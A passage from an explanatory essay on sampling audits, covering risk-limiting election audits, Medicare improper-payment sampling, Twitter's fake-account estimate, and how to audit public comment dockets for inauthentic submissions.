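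Next, the auditors need numbers that nobody could have predicted or picked. In Georgia in November 2026, randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The 20 digits form a seed for a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns one starting number into as many random-looking numbers as the auditors need. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an observer with a laptop can check that officials pulled the right ballots. When auditors in Merced County, California, chose a seed in 2011, each of the four people in the room supplied two of the digits, so one honest person was enough to spoil an attempt to rig the draw.

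Officials have to finalize the manifest before anyone rolls the dice for the seed, because someone who knew the seed could arrange the manifest so that the draw missed the bad ballots.

Auditors then fetch the ballots and read them by hand. Under the procedure in *SOBA* (2011), they count any listed ballot they can't find as a vote for the runner-up. Missing ballots can therefore make the audit longer, but they can't help a wrong result pass.

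### The running score

In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors need to know only who reportedly won and by how much. The best-known method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, built on a test that the mathematician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Let *s* be the winner's reported share of the votes cast for the top two candidates, and let a score *T* start at 1. After each draw:

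- If the ballot shows a vote for the winner, multiply *T* by *s* / 0.5.
- If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply *T* by (1 − *s*) / 0.5.
- If it shows neither, leave *T* alone.

For each ballot they draw, the auditors multiply *T* by the probability of drawing that kind of ballot if the reported shares are right, divided by the probability if the election was a tie. They stop and confirm the result when *T* reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5 percent.

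Suppose the winner reportedly got 55 percent and the loser 45, a margin of 10 points. Each vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first 32 ballots are all for the winner, *T* passes 20 and the audit is over. Normally the votes are mixed, and *T* climbs slowly. The average change in its logarithm per ballot is

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.0050

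and it has to climb by ln 20, or 3.00, so the auditors can expect to draw about 600 ballots. If those 600 split 330 to 270, exactly as reported, *T* is 20.2. If they split 315 to 285, *T* is back at about 1, because that split fits a tie as well as it fits a 10-point win. An even split brings *T* down to 0.05.

The reason for stopping at 20 can be explained with a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each ballot, so that her money rises and falls with *T*. In a tied election, half the ballots multiply her money by 1.1 and half by 0.9, and on average she breaks even. If she quit on reaching $20 and got there more than one time in 20, she would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse than fair and she is even less likely to reach $20. So the auditors wrongly confirm the result at most 5 percent of the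 time, however many ballots they draw.

With the running score, the auditor can check the result after every ballot without raising the error rate above its limit. An ordinary significance test has a 5 percent error rate only if the auditor draws a sample of fixed size and checks the result once. If the auditor checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first favourable result, the error rate rises to about 19 percent.

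### How many ballots it takes

The number of ballots auditors must examine depends heavily on the margin. For a risk limit of 10 percent, Lindeman and Stark expect auditors to examine 120 ballots if the winner got 60 percent of the vote, 480 for 55 percent and 3,860 for 52 percent. Their version of the rule plans for a share one point below the reported figure, in case the machines were slightly off. As with other samples, the total number of ballots cast hardly matters. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and examining about 97 of them would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's win in the state with 61 percent. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

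These are averages, and a particular audit can take much longer. Election offices also prefer to fetch ballots in large rounds instead of one at a time, and they want a good chance of finishing in the first round. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives the number of ballots each state would have needed in 2016 for a 90 percent chance of doing so. Iowa, with a margin of 10.1 points, would have needed 1,520 ballots under BRAVO if the auditors calculated the score only at the end of the round. Florida, with a margin of 1.2 points, would have needed 96,608. A rule designed for rounds cut both figures by about half. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes another such rule, which Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used in an audit.

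If the reported winner lost, *T* tends to shrink towards zero. Auditors can order a full hand count at any time without raising the risk. Lindeman and Stark's version requires a full count once *T* falls below 0.011.

### Comparing ballots with the machine's record

Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the voting system kept a record of how it read each one. In a ballot-level comparison audit, they draw a ballot, read it, and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot. With a 10 percent risk limit, they can stop after 4.8 / *m* ballots if they find no errors, where *m* is the winner's lead divided by all the ballots cast.

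In a contest with 10,000 ballots, 4,000 for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, the lead is 500 votes, so *m* is 5 percent and a comparison audit needs 96 ballots. BRAVO, a polling audit, would need about 1,400 on average at the same risk limit. In a polling audit, a single ballot for the winner is weak evidence because a tied election would also produce many such ballots. In a comparison audit, the reported winner can have lost only if the machine misread many ballots, and 96 correct readings in a row make that unlikely. The sample for a comparison audit grows in proportion to 1/*m*, while the sample for a polling audit grows in proportion to 1/*m*².

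Errors prolong the audit. In this example, if the machine counted a vote for the winner on a ballot that has no vote marked, the auditors must check 28 more ballots. If the ballot is marked for the runner-up, they must check 140 more.

Merced County's system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so the auditors scanned all 7,120 and a graduate student wrote software to interpret the images. The winner of the mayoral race led by 192 votes. The auditors drew 198 ballots, found that every one matched the software's interpretation, and stopped. The software's totals gave the same winner as the official ones, so the audit confirmed the official result too.

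### Audits as tests of averages

Researchers used to devise a separate audit for each type of election. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced SHANGRLA, a method that reduces most of these audits to one problem. In a race between Alice and Bob, auditors score each ballot 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob, and ½ if it is for neither or both. Alice won if and only if the average score over all the ballots is more than ½. To confirm her win, auditors try to reject the hypothesis that the average is ½ or less.

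Other voting rules only change the scoring. If Alice needs a share *f* of the valid votes, where *f* is more than half, each ballot for her scores 1/(2*f*), each valid ballot for someone else scores 0, and invalid ballots still score ½. Her share is above *f* exactly when the average is above ½. Comparison audits work the same way, with scores based on the errors in the machine's records. Officials in San Francisco tried the software in a pilot in November 2019.

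Stark's later paper, *ALPHA* (2022), deals with how to test such an average. For yes-or-no outcomes, the BRAVO rule becomes

*T* × *η*/*μ* for a yes, and *T* × (1 − *η*)/(1 − *μ*) for a no,

where *μ* is the share of yeses under the claim that the auditor wants to reject and *η* (eta) is the share that the auditor expects. BRAVO is the case in which *μ* is ½ and *η* is the winner's reported share. But if the claim is true, the average multiplier is

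*μ* × *η*/*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *η*)/(1 − *μ*) = *η* + (1 − *η*) = 1

whatever *η* is. The game is fair for any guess, so the auditor can change the guess before every draw, using the ballots seen so far. This is what the name stands for: an audit that learns from previously hand-audited ballots. ALPHA also works for samples that never draw the same ballot twice and for strata sampled separately, neither of which BRAVO can handle.

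Learning the true vote shares from the sample helps when the reported shares are wrong. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) found that BRAVO is best when auditors know the true margin approximately, and that other methods are more efficient when they have no reliable information about it.

### The 2026 audits and their critics

Georgia audited 20 contests from the November 2026 midterms, including all 14 of its congressional races, at a 5 percent risk limit. According to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), staff hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots in about a week. They made 1,539,171 checks, each of one ballot for one contest, and 99.98 percent matched the reported results. Officials attributed the remaining discrepancies, roughly 300, to ordinary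 hand-counting errors. Colorado's midterm audit found no discrepancies, according to its Secretary of State (Focal News, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026).

Georgia's audit covered a million ballots, compared with Merced's 198, but Georgia's staff counted whole batches averaging 1,750 ballots each. Auditors learn much less from the ballots in one batch than from the same number drawn individually. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 individual ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

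Texas began its first statewide audit that month, also with 20 ten-sided dice. In the US Senate race, Democrat James Talarico had beaten Republican Ken Paxton by 12 points. For a lead that size, BRAVO would need about 415 ballots on average at a 5 percent risk limit. Texas law allows a full hand count if the sample isn't convincing. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes, and demanded a check of all the paper. Joe Oltmann, an activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". Neither objection is very good, because a small fraction of the votes can be strong evidence and the dice only prevent officials from choosing which ballots to examine.

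Logan also demanded an investigation into whether the people who voted were eligible, which the audit can't help with. Auditors check whether officials counted the ballots correctly. They assume that each ballot came from someone entitled to vote, which other procedures have to ensure.

Griffiths (2026), a former auditor, also objects in *Auditing the Audits*, an essay for the advocacy group Election Truth Alliance on swing states' audits of the 2024 election, that the officials who run an election usually also certify it, and that they rarely widen an audit when discrepancies turn up. A proper risk-limiting audit answers the second point, because the stopping rule requires officials to keep drawing ballots until the score is high enough, and observers can redo the arithmetic. The first point is harder to dismiss, because the same officials keep the ballots, and no calculation on the sample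 will reveal that someone swapped them beforehand. Lindeman and Stark write that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost any ballots, so they want a separate check of how officials stored and guarded them.

Stark himself has made the most serious criticism, which concerns machines that print a ballot for the voter. In experiments, voters rarely checked the printout and rarely noticed errors in it, even after being told to look. If a machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the hand count will match the scanner's count and both will be wrong. In Stark's view, an audit of such printouts can't limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner.

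Georgia's Secretary of State announced in July 2026 that a review of ballot images from a June election had traced every ballot error to hand-marked ballots (The Citizen, *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots*, 2026). This suggests that scanners read machine printing reliably, but it doesn't answer Stark's objection, because an image of a printout can't show whom the voter meant to choose. The subtitle of Appel and Stark's *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020) puts creating a meaningful paper trail before auditing.

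### The test applied to a docket

Suppose an agency wants to state that fewer than 10 percent of the comments in a docket are inauthentic. In SHANGRLA's terms, authentic comments need a supermajority of 90 percent. The auditor tries to reject the opposite claim, that at least 10 percent are inauthentic, at a 5 percent risk limit. This means that if at least 10 percent are inauthentic, the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of concluding otherwise.

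The auditor also has to choose a share of inauthentic comments to plan for, say 2 percent. With *μ* = 0.90 and *η* = 0.98, each authentic comment multiplies *T* by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and each inauthentic one multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. One inauthentic comment therefore cancels the progress from about 19 authentic ones. The test stops when *T* reaches 20, so the number of draws depends on how many inauthentic comments turn up.

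| Inauthentic comments found | Draws needed | Chance if the true share is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 48% |
| 1 | 56 | 24% |
| 2 | 75 | 12% |
| 3 | 95 | 7% |
| 4 or more | 115 or more | 9% |

The average gain in ln *T* per draw is 0.98 × ln 1.089 + 0.02 × ln 0.2, or 0.051, which implies about 58 draws on average. The exact figure is nearer 60, because *T* usually overshoots 20 a little on the last draw. A fixed sample of 29 comments, all authentic, would reject the same claim, but an auditor who found one inauthentic comment among the 29 would fail to reject it and could not simply add more. The sequential test needs seven more draws than the fixed sample when every comment is authentic, but it lets the auditor keep drawing after finding an inauthentic one.

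The choice of 2 percent matters more than it seems to. If the true share is 5 percent, the docket is still well under the limit and ought to pass. Yet the gains and losses then almost exactly cancel, and the auditor would need about 7,000 draws on average. With a true share a little higher than that, the test would probably never stop. Planning for 5 percent changes the multipliers to 1.056 and 0.5, and gives these averages:

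| Planned share | Average draws if the true share is 2% | Average draws if the true share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | about 7,000 |
| 5% | 77 | 179 |

An auditor without a good idea of the true share should plan for the higher figure, since this requires only about 20 more draws if the docket turns out to be cleaner, or use ALPHA and adjust the plan as results come in. This problem is usually milder in elections, where the machines report a margin that is normally about right, than in comment dockets, where nobody reports the inauthentic share in advance.

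The test can also work in the other direction, to reject the claim that at most 10 percent of comments are inauthentic. An auditor who plans for 40 percent multiplies *T* by 4 for each inauthentic comment and by 0.67 for each authentic one. Three inauthentic comments in a row are enough to reject the claim. In a docket like the FCC's, where 81 percent were fabricated, the test would finish within five draws about 95 percent of the time if the auditor recognised every fake.

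A public seed is at least as useful here as in an election, because an agency often has a position on the rule and its opponents will suspect it of picking a sample that favors that position. The agency can answer them by publishing the complete list of comments first, then rolling dice for the seed in front of witnesses from both sides.

### Comments have no paper trail

A ballot in a sealed box is the vote itself, and two people who look at it will nearly always agree on what it shows, but a comment doesn't show who sent it. The risk limit, like a margin of error, makes no allowance for misclassified comments. Suppose 20 percent of a docket is inauthentic, but the auditor recognises only one fake in ten. The auditor will classify 2 percent of the sampled comments as inauthentic, so the test will almost always pass the docket, stopping after about 58 draws, despite the 5 percent risk limit.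 Stark's objection to machine-printed ballots is even stronger here, because voters at least had a chance to read the printout, while many people whose names appear on comments have never heard of the docket.

The manifest is less of an obstacle, though an auditor has to do some work to turn the docket into a sound list of comments. The audit can still work if the list is imperfect. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) replaces the usual exact manifest with a statistical one and reserves part of the risk limit for preliminary checks, including one for duplicate identifiers. An agency could similarly use 2 percentage points of its 5% risk limit to test the list and the other 3 to test the comments. *T* would then have to reach 33.3 instead of 20, which takes 42 authentic comments in a row instead of 36.

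A full hand count settles a doubtful election, but a full check of comments may leave many unresolved, so the auditor has to decide during the test how to score them. Counting them as inauthentic follows the rule for missing ballots and keeps the risk limit valid. But a docket in which 2 percent of comments are truly inauthentic could then pass only if fewer than about 8 percent of its authentic comments stayed unresolved, and email surveys leave far more unresolved. The auditor could instead score unresolved comments ½, like blank ballots, which amounts to leaving them out. The docket would then pass easily, but the result would apply only to the comments the auditor resolved. That could be badly misleading, because comments from invented participants are especially likely to stay unresolved.

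An agency has no full count to fall back on, so it needs another way to end an inconclusive test. It can use confidence sequences, which *RiLACS* (2021) applies to elections. The auditor uses the same draws to test every possible share at once (1 percent, 2 percent and so on). The shares the auditor hasn't yet rejected form an interval that narrows as the draws accumulate. Only one of the shares tested is the true one, so the chance of ever rejecting it is still at most 5 percent. An agency that runs out of time or money can stop and publish the current interval, along with the number of comments it couldn't resolve.

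## How auditors sample for fraud in payments and accounts

Election officials can count all the ballots if a sample is unconvincing, but auditors of company invoices, Medicare bills and social media accounts rarely have the resources to examine everything, so they have to act on the sample they have. They also deal with missing records and people who don't answer their letters, which makes their work more like an audit of comments.

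### How many clean items are enough

Sometimes an auditor expects few or no bad items and only wants to confirm this. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes the usual method. The auditor picks the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable, checks a random sample, and if it contains no errors, concludes that the true rate is below that threshold.

The sample size follows from one line of probability. If a share *p* of a docket is inauthentic, a random draw produces an authentic comment with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that this would happen at most 5 percent of the time:

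(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To rule out a share of 5 percent, the auditor needs a sample of 59 comments, all of them authentic (−2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up). To rule out 1 percent, the auditor needs 299. For a small share *p*, the required sample is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

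A docket can contain many fakes even when an auditor finds none in a sample. If an auditor checks 59 comments from a docket of a million and judges them all authentic, the docket could still contain nearly 50,000 fakes, or 5 percent. If the auditor spots only half of all fakes, that upper limit rises to 10 percent.

If the auditor finds one inauthentic comment among the 59, the docket contains at least one, but the auditor can estimate the total share only roughly. It could be anywhere from 0.09 to 7.8 percent, with each limit wrong in at most 5 percent of samples. The auditor can no longer rule out a share of 5 percent, but has no good evidence that it is that high. Even if the true share is only 0.5 percent, a tenth of what the auditor set out to exclude, a sample of 59 has about a one in four chance of including a fake.

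Company auditors look up such limits in standard tables. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a sample of 300 items with no errors gives an upper limit of 1.0 percent on the error rate. The limit rises to 1.6 percent with one error and to 5.6 percent with ten.

As with ballots, an auditor who finds one fake can draw more comments only if the plan allowed for it from the start. ISO (2022), the international standards body, publishes two-stage plans for audits in which each inspection is expensive. The auditor accepts if the first sample has no bad items, rejects if it has too many, and draws a second sample if the result is in between. To rule out a fake rate of 5 percent, for example, an auditor could check 70 comments and accept the docket if all are authentic. If exactly one is inauthentic, the auditor checks 30 more and accepts if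 all of those are authentic. The chance of wrongly accepting a docket with 5 percent fakes is 4.9 percent. The first sample has 11 more comments than it would need if the plan had no second sample.

Discovery sampling is a poor fit for a docket already under heavy suspicion. In the FCC's docket, the first comment drawn would have had a four-in-five chance of being fabricated, and the auditor would have learned from it only that the fabricated share was not negligible. An ordinary estimate of that share, with a margin of error, is far more useful in such cases.

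### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

A $50,000 invoice matters more than a $50 one, but an auditor who draws invoices at random is equally likely to pick either. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to.

Suppose a company has $2 million in invoices and the auditor wants 100 draws. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random starting point in the first $20,000, and then takes every 20,000th dollar. A $200 invoice has a 1 percent chance of selection, a $10,000 invoice has a 50 percent chance, and the auditor is certain to examine any invoice of $20,000 or more. If all the selected invoices are correct, the earlier formula applies to dollars, and the auditor can say that at most about 3 percent of the $2 million, or $60,000, is wrong.

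Errors are often partial. If a selected $8,000 invoice should have been $6,000, a quarter of it is wrong. The draw stands for $20,000, so the auditor projects a $5,000 overstatement, a quarter of that amount. The method is good at catching inflated bills, because inflating a bill makes the auditor more likely to draw it, but bad at catching bills that are too low or missing from the list.

Comments have no dollar value, so an auditor who wants to sample them by size needs another measure, and the most natural one is the number of names on each submission. Suppose a docket has 990 individual letters and 10 petitions with 5,000 names each. A random sample of 100 submissions would miss all ten petitions about 35 percent of the time, although they hold 98 percent of the names. If the auditor samples names instead, about 98 of every 100 draws will come from the petitions, and the auditor can investigate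 each person drawn. Sampling names also preserves the useful incentive from accounting, because adding false names to a petition makes the auditor more likely to draw one.

Other measures are weaker. Length is a bad one, because a language model can turn one sentence into ten pages. Claimed membership is also weak, because an organisation that says it speaks for 40,000 members supplies that figure itself. An agency could instead sample most heavily from the comments it relied on when it wrote the rule. That would be a sensible check on the agency's evidence, but it wouldn't by itself give the inauthentic share of the docket. The auditor has to choose the measure before drawing the sample, because the inauthentic share of submissions can be very different from the inauthentic share of names.

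### Medicare's error rate

Traditional Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service. Officials check a sample of the bills every year. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the health department's inspector general began these checks in 1996 with about 6,000 claims, enough to estimate a national error rate but not separate rates by contractor or type of service. CMS took over the estimates in 2003 and enlarged the sample. Its programme is called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT).

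The auditors divide claims into strata, parts of the list that they sample separately, by type of service and month. An outside contractor then compares the medical records for each sampled claim with Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and billing. If a $300 claim should have been $200, the contractor counts $100 as improper. If stratum *k* has *N*ₖ claims and the sample includes *n*ₖ of them, each sampled claim stands for *N*ₖ/*n*ₖ claims. The auditors multiply the improper dollars by these weights, do the same for all the dollars paid, and divide:

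improper payment rate = weighted improper dollars / weighted dollars paid

They also adjust the result to match each contractor's known total payments. An auditor of comments could similarly adjust for the number of comments submitted by web form, email and bulk upload, which the agency knows exactly.

CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* has the latest figures. Auditors drew 49,061 claims and used 37,651 of them, excluding the rest mostly for administrative reasons, such as a contractor returning a claim or failing to process it in time. The estimated improper payment rate was 6.55 percent, or $28.8 billion out of $439.9 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.9 to 7.2 percent. The claims dated from July 2023 to June 2024, and CMS published the rate in January 2026.

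For a simple random sample of that size, the formula for an ordinary proportion would give a margin of 0.25 percentage points. The actual margin is about 0.65, because claims vary greatly in value and CMS samples some services more heavily than others. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. For Wyoming, with 76 claims, the estimate was 18.5 percent and the interval ran from minus 7 to 44 percent. A negative rate is impossible here, which is a sign that the usual formula is unreliable for this group.

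### When missing paperwork counts as an error

CMS counts a payment as improper if the doctor or hospital doesn't send the medical records, or if the records don't contain enough to justify the bill, for example because a doctor's order is missing. These two categories made up 65 percent of improper payments in the 2025 figures. Counting them as improper raised the rate from about 2.3 percent to 6.55 percent.

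Such rules can greatly affect the measured rate. The share of payments with no documentation jumped from 0.5 percent in 2002 to 5.4 percent in 2003, when CMS took over the programme, and fell to 0.7 percent two years later. The overall rate rose from 3.6 percent in 2008 to 12.4 percent in 2009, mostly because reviewers found many more cases of inadequate documentation and unnecessary treatment. Stricter review is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in doctors' billing practices. An agency that audits dockets every year would likewise have to keep its verification standard constant for the results to be comparable.

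The convention is reasonable because a hospital that bills Medicare has taken public money, must keep records to support the bill, and could otherwise escape an audit by ignoring it. But a bill for a real hip operation counts as improper if a signature is missing, just like a bill for an operation that never happened. CMS (2026) stresses that the rate "is not a measure of fraud". It also includes about $1 billion of underpayments.

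The rate can also miss fraud. A supplier with convincing forged records may pass the review, and CMS warns that the payments it counts as correct could include fraud that reviewers didn't notice. In the 2025 sample, the most common problem with claims for urological supplies, such as catheters, was that the supplier never responded. Many of these claims counted as errors of zero dollars and so added nothing to the improper payment rate, because Medicare had suspended the payments as part of a fraud case called Operation Gold Rush.

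Officials pursue fraud separately. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, says that one type of contractor investigates suspicious claims and refers cases to law enforcement, while others use audits and reviews to identify and recover improper payments. Even so, according to GAO's *Medicare*, published in November 2026, medical equipment suppliers might be able to get around the programme's enrolment screening, and CMS had not assessed how likely this was or how much harm it could do.

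Federal reporting rules also offer a different way to treat missing evidence. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, describes a category of "unknown" payments that an agency can't classify as proper or improper because the documentation is missing or insufficient. This is usually the better model for comments.

### Demanding money back from a sample

Medicare's contractors also use samples to recover money from individual providers. A contractor draws a random sample of one provider's claims, reviews them, and projects the overpayments onto all the provider's claims for the period. The provider may then have to repay money for thousands of claims that nobody examined. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) contains the contractors' instructions.

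Contractors normally demand less than the estimated overpayment, since the estimate could be too high by chance. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan that follows CMS's policy, uses the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval and calls this "a benefit to providers". For example, suppose a clinic submitted 10,000 claims, and a sample of 100 has an average overpayment of $50 with a standard deviation of $120.

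1. The best estimate of the total overpayment is 10,000 × $50, or $500,000.
2. The standard error of the average is $120 / √100, or $12.
3. The one-sided 90 percent limit is 1.28 standard errors below the average, which is $50 − $15.36, or $34.64.
4. The contractor demands 10,000 × $34.64, or about $346,000.

If the interval is accurate, the demand will exceed the true overpayment in about one case in ten. A larger sample would raise the demand, to about $423,000 with 400 claims and the same average. The uncertainty from a smaller sample therefore favors the clinic over the contractor.

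Providers still have plenty of reasons to contest extrapolated repayment demands. *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, an ICD10monitor article sympathetic to providers, reports that these demands are sometimes large enough to bankrupt them, and that statisticians who review the calculations are "almost uniformly horrified by the lack of scientific discipline". Lawyers defending providers hire these statisticians, who therefore probably see the worst cases and have some incentive to criticize. But their complaint is serious, because a lower confidence limit protects the provider only if the contractor drew the sample properly and calculated the limit correctly. The limit may be inaccurate if most claims are correct and a few have very large errors.

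The provider can also dispute the findings on individual claims. In the example, each sampled claim represents 100 claims, so if the clinic shows that one $600 overpayment finding was wrong, the estimate falls by $60,000.

Congress and CMS have also restricted extrapolation. Under a 2003 law, contractors may extrapolate only if a provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or if documented efforts to educate the provider have failed. CMS's *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005) added this restriction to the contractors' manual. According to AAPC, an association for medical coders, contractors also need CMS's approval before sending their findings if the estimate exceeds $500,000 or a quarter of the provider's Medicare revenue for the previous year. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation*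 (2019), told its clients that the revised guidance gave them more opportunity to examine a contractor's method.

### Twitter's 5 percent

The best-known audit of fake participants is probably Twitter's. The company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", the people who used Twitter on a given day and could see advertisements. Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) quotes the filing for the last quarter of 2021, in which Twitter attributed the figure to an internal review of a sample of accounts. Quartz noted that Twitter also warned in the filing that the true number "could be higher than we have estimated". Dawn reported that the 5 percent figure had not changed in the company's filings since 2013.

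In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. He soon tried to withdraw, citing fake accounts as a main reason, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He complained that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day. Fortune (2022) reported that in August he said the deal should go ahead on its original terms if Twitter explained how it sampled those accounts and confirmed that they were real.

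The complaint about the sample size was weak because the daily samples added up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter, according to Twitter's reply to the court, published in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022). For a share of 5 percent, a random sample of 9,000 has a margin of error of about 0.45 percentage points. Nobody was relying on a single day's 100 accounts, which would have a margin of more than 4 points.

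Musk's question about how Twitter confirmed the accounts was much better. Reviewers examined each sampled account by hand, using public posts and private data such as IP addresses, phone numbers and location, according to Outlook Business' *Twitter Says It Removes 1 Million Spam Accounts A Day*. The private data probably made them better at spotting fakes than any outsider could be, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't repeat their work. Twitter hadn't kept some of the data, so the old verdicts were hard to check even during the lawsuit. If the reviewers had flagged 4 percent of accounts but missed half the fakes, the true share would have been 8 percent, whatever the sample size.

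Musk's own estimate was no better. Twitter pointed out that his team had run a public bot-detection tool on a different set of accounts, which left out some of the daily users in question and included other accounts. The tool had also classified Musk's account as a likely bot. He completed the purchase at the original price in October 2022, before the case came to trial, so no court decided whether the 5 percent figure was right.

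An agency that audits a docket could easily face the same dispute, because it can publish its random seed and arithmetic but not commenters' phone numbers or private replies. It could at least keep the evidence behind each verdict and have a second team, chosen by someone else, classify some of the same comments without seeing the first team's answers.

### Silence and the choice of bound

An agency has to decide before it draws a sample whether a commenter's silence counts as a failure. Suppose it contacts 500 people named on comments, and 150 confirm that they sent them, 50 deny it and 300 don't answer. The inauthentic share is 70 percent under Medicare's rule, which counts silence as a failure, and 10 percent if only denials count. Medicare's rule would be unfair here, because a commenter has received no money, has no duty to keep records, and may have taken the agency's email for spam.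 But dropping the 300 would tend to hide invented participants, so the agency should report them as unknown and use surveys and other evidence to narrow the range where possible.

The agency also has to choose which confidence bound to act on. To reassure the public that a docket is mostly authentic, it should use the upper bound on the number of fakes, as in discovery sampling, so that an unlucky sample doesn't hide a large number of them. It should use the lower bound, as in overpayment recovery, to warn that a docket is unreliable or to give one side's comments less weight. The accused side includes everyone on it who wrote a real letter, and they have an even stronger claim to the benefit of the doubt than a clinic that billed incorrectly.

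The confidence level can also decide the outcome. Suppose an agency plans to issue a warning if more than 20 percent of comments are inauthentic, and it finds 92 in a fully resolved sample of 400, or 23 percent. At Medicare's one-sided 90 percent confidence level, the lower limit is 20.3 percent, so the agency would issue the warning. At 95 percent, the lower limit is 19.5 percent, so it would not. An agency that chose the level after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to issue the warning.

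## Drawing a random sample from a comment docket

An agency with a large docket often has no list of every comment, whereas a petition office can number the lines on a petition and Medicare has a record of every claim it paid. The comments may be spread across a government database, email archives, boxes of paper and attached files, and the total on the website can be wrong.

### The number on the website

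Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of "comments received" on Regulations.gov. The form asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation, and if so, how many. The question was useful for groups that attached petitions, but the site added whatever number people entered, up to 999,999, to the docket's total without comparing it with the file.

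In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Abigail Haddad, a data engineer, and Christopher Marcum, a former White House statistician, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket. On the morning of July 16, the docket showed 310 comments. They submitted one more and stated that its attachment represented 999,999 people or organisations. The next day the total was over a million.

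Haddad and Marcum had become suspicious of the comment total for a proposed rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that would give political appointees power over research grants. *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (McKenzie, 2026) reported 496,769 comments at the close of the comment period. Haddad and Marcum guessed that the true number was closer to the roughly 50,000 that OMB had posted by then. Their guess was too low, because OMB eventually posted about 164,000, but the official total was still too high by a factor of three.

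The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question on September 4. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out the date from archived copies of the site's code. They also compared the received and posted totals for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two totals were close for most rules, but a maintenance order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad couldn't prove that someone had inflated the number, but they could think of no other explanation. The old totals are still on the site.

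A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a harmless explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received 121,798 comments on a water rule and posted 2,095, but 47 of the posted comments were sample letters, each representing a mass campaign.

A wrong total doesn't bias the estimated inauthentic share if the auditor samples from a sound list, but it distorts any count of inauthentic comments calculated from that share. If 10 percent of the comments on the grants rule were inauthentic, there would be about 16,500 of them, but multiplying that share by the official total would give nearly 50,000.

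### Which dockets are worth auditing

Most dockets are too small to need a sample. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million posted comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov. That is an average of 317 per docket, but the average is misleading because the distribution has a heavy tail, with a small number of dockets receiving an enormous number of comments.

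For *Tax Regulations* (2026), GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random. One had received 11,050 comments, and the other nine had received 280 in total. One of those nine had received none.

Marcum and Paine found that the tail of the docket-size distribution has grown heavier over time. It roughly follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes dockets rarer by about the same factor. However, a strict power law fails in recent years, and the lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, fits about as well. Posted comments averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. These figures exclude the FCC.

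A government could therefore cover a large part of all comments by auditing a few dockets a year. It could audit every docket with more than, say, 10,000 comments. If staff had doubts about a docket of 25, they could check every comment. The threshold should be based only on comments that staff can locate. Otherwise the Airbus order, which has four comments, would be near the top of the list.

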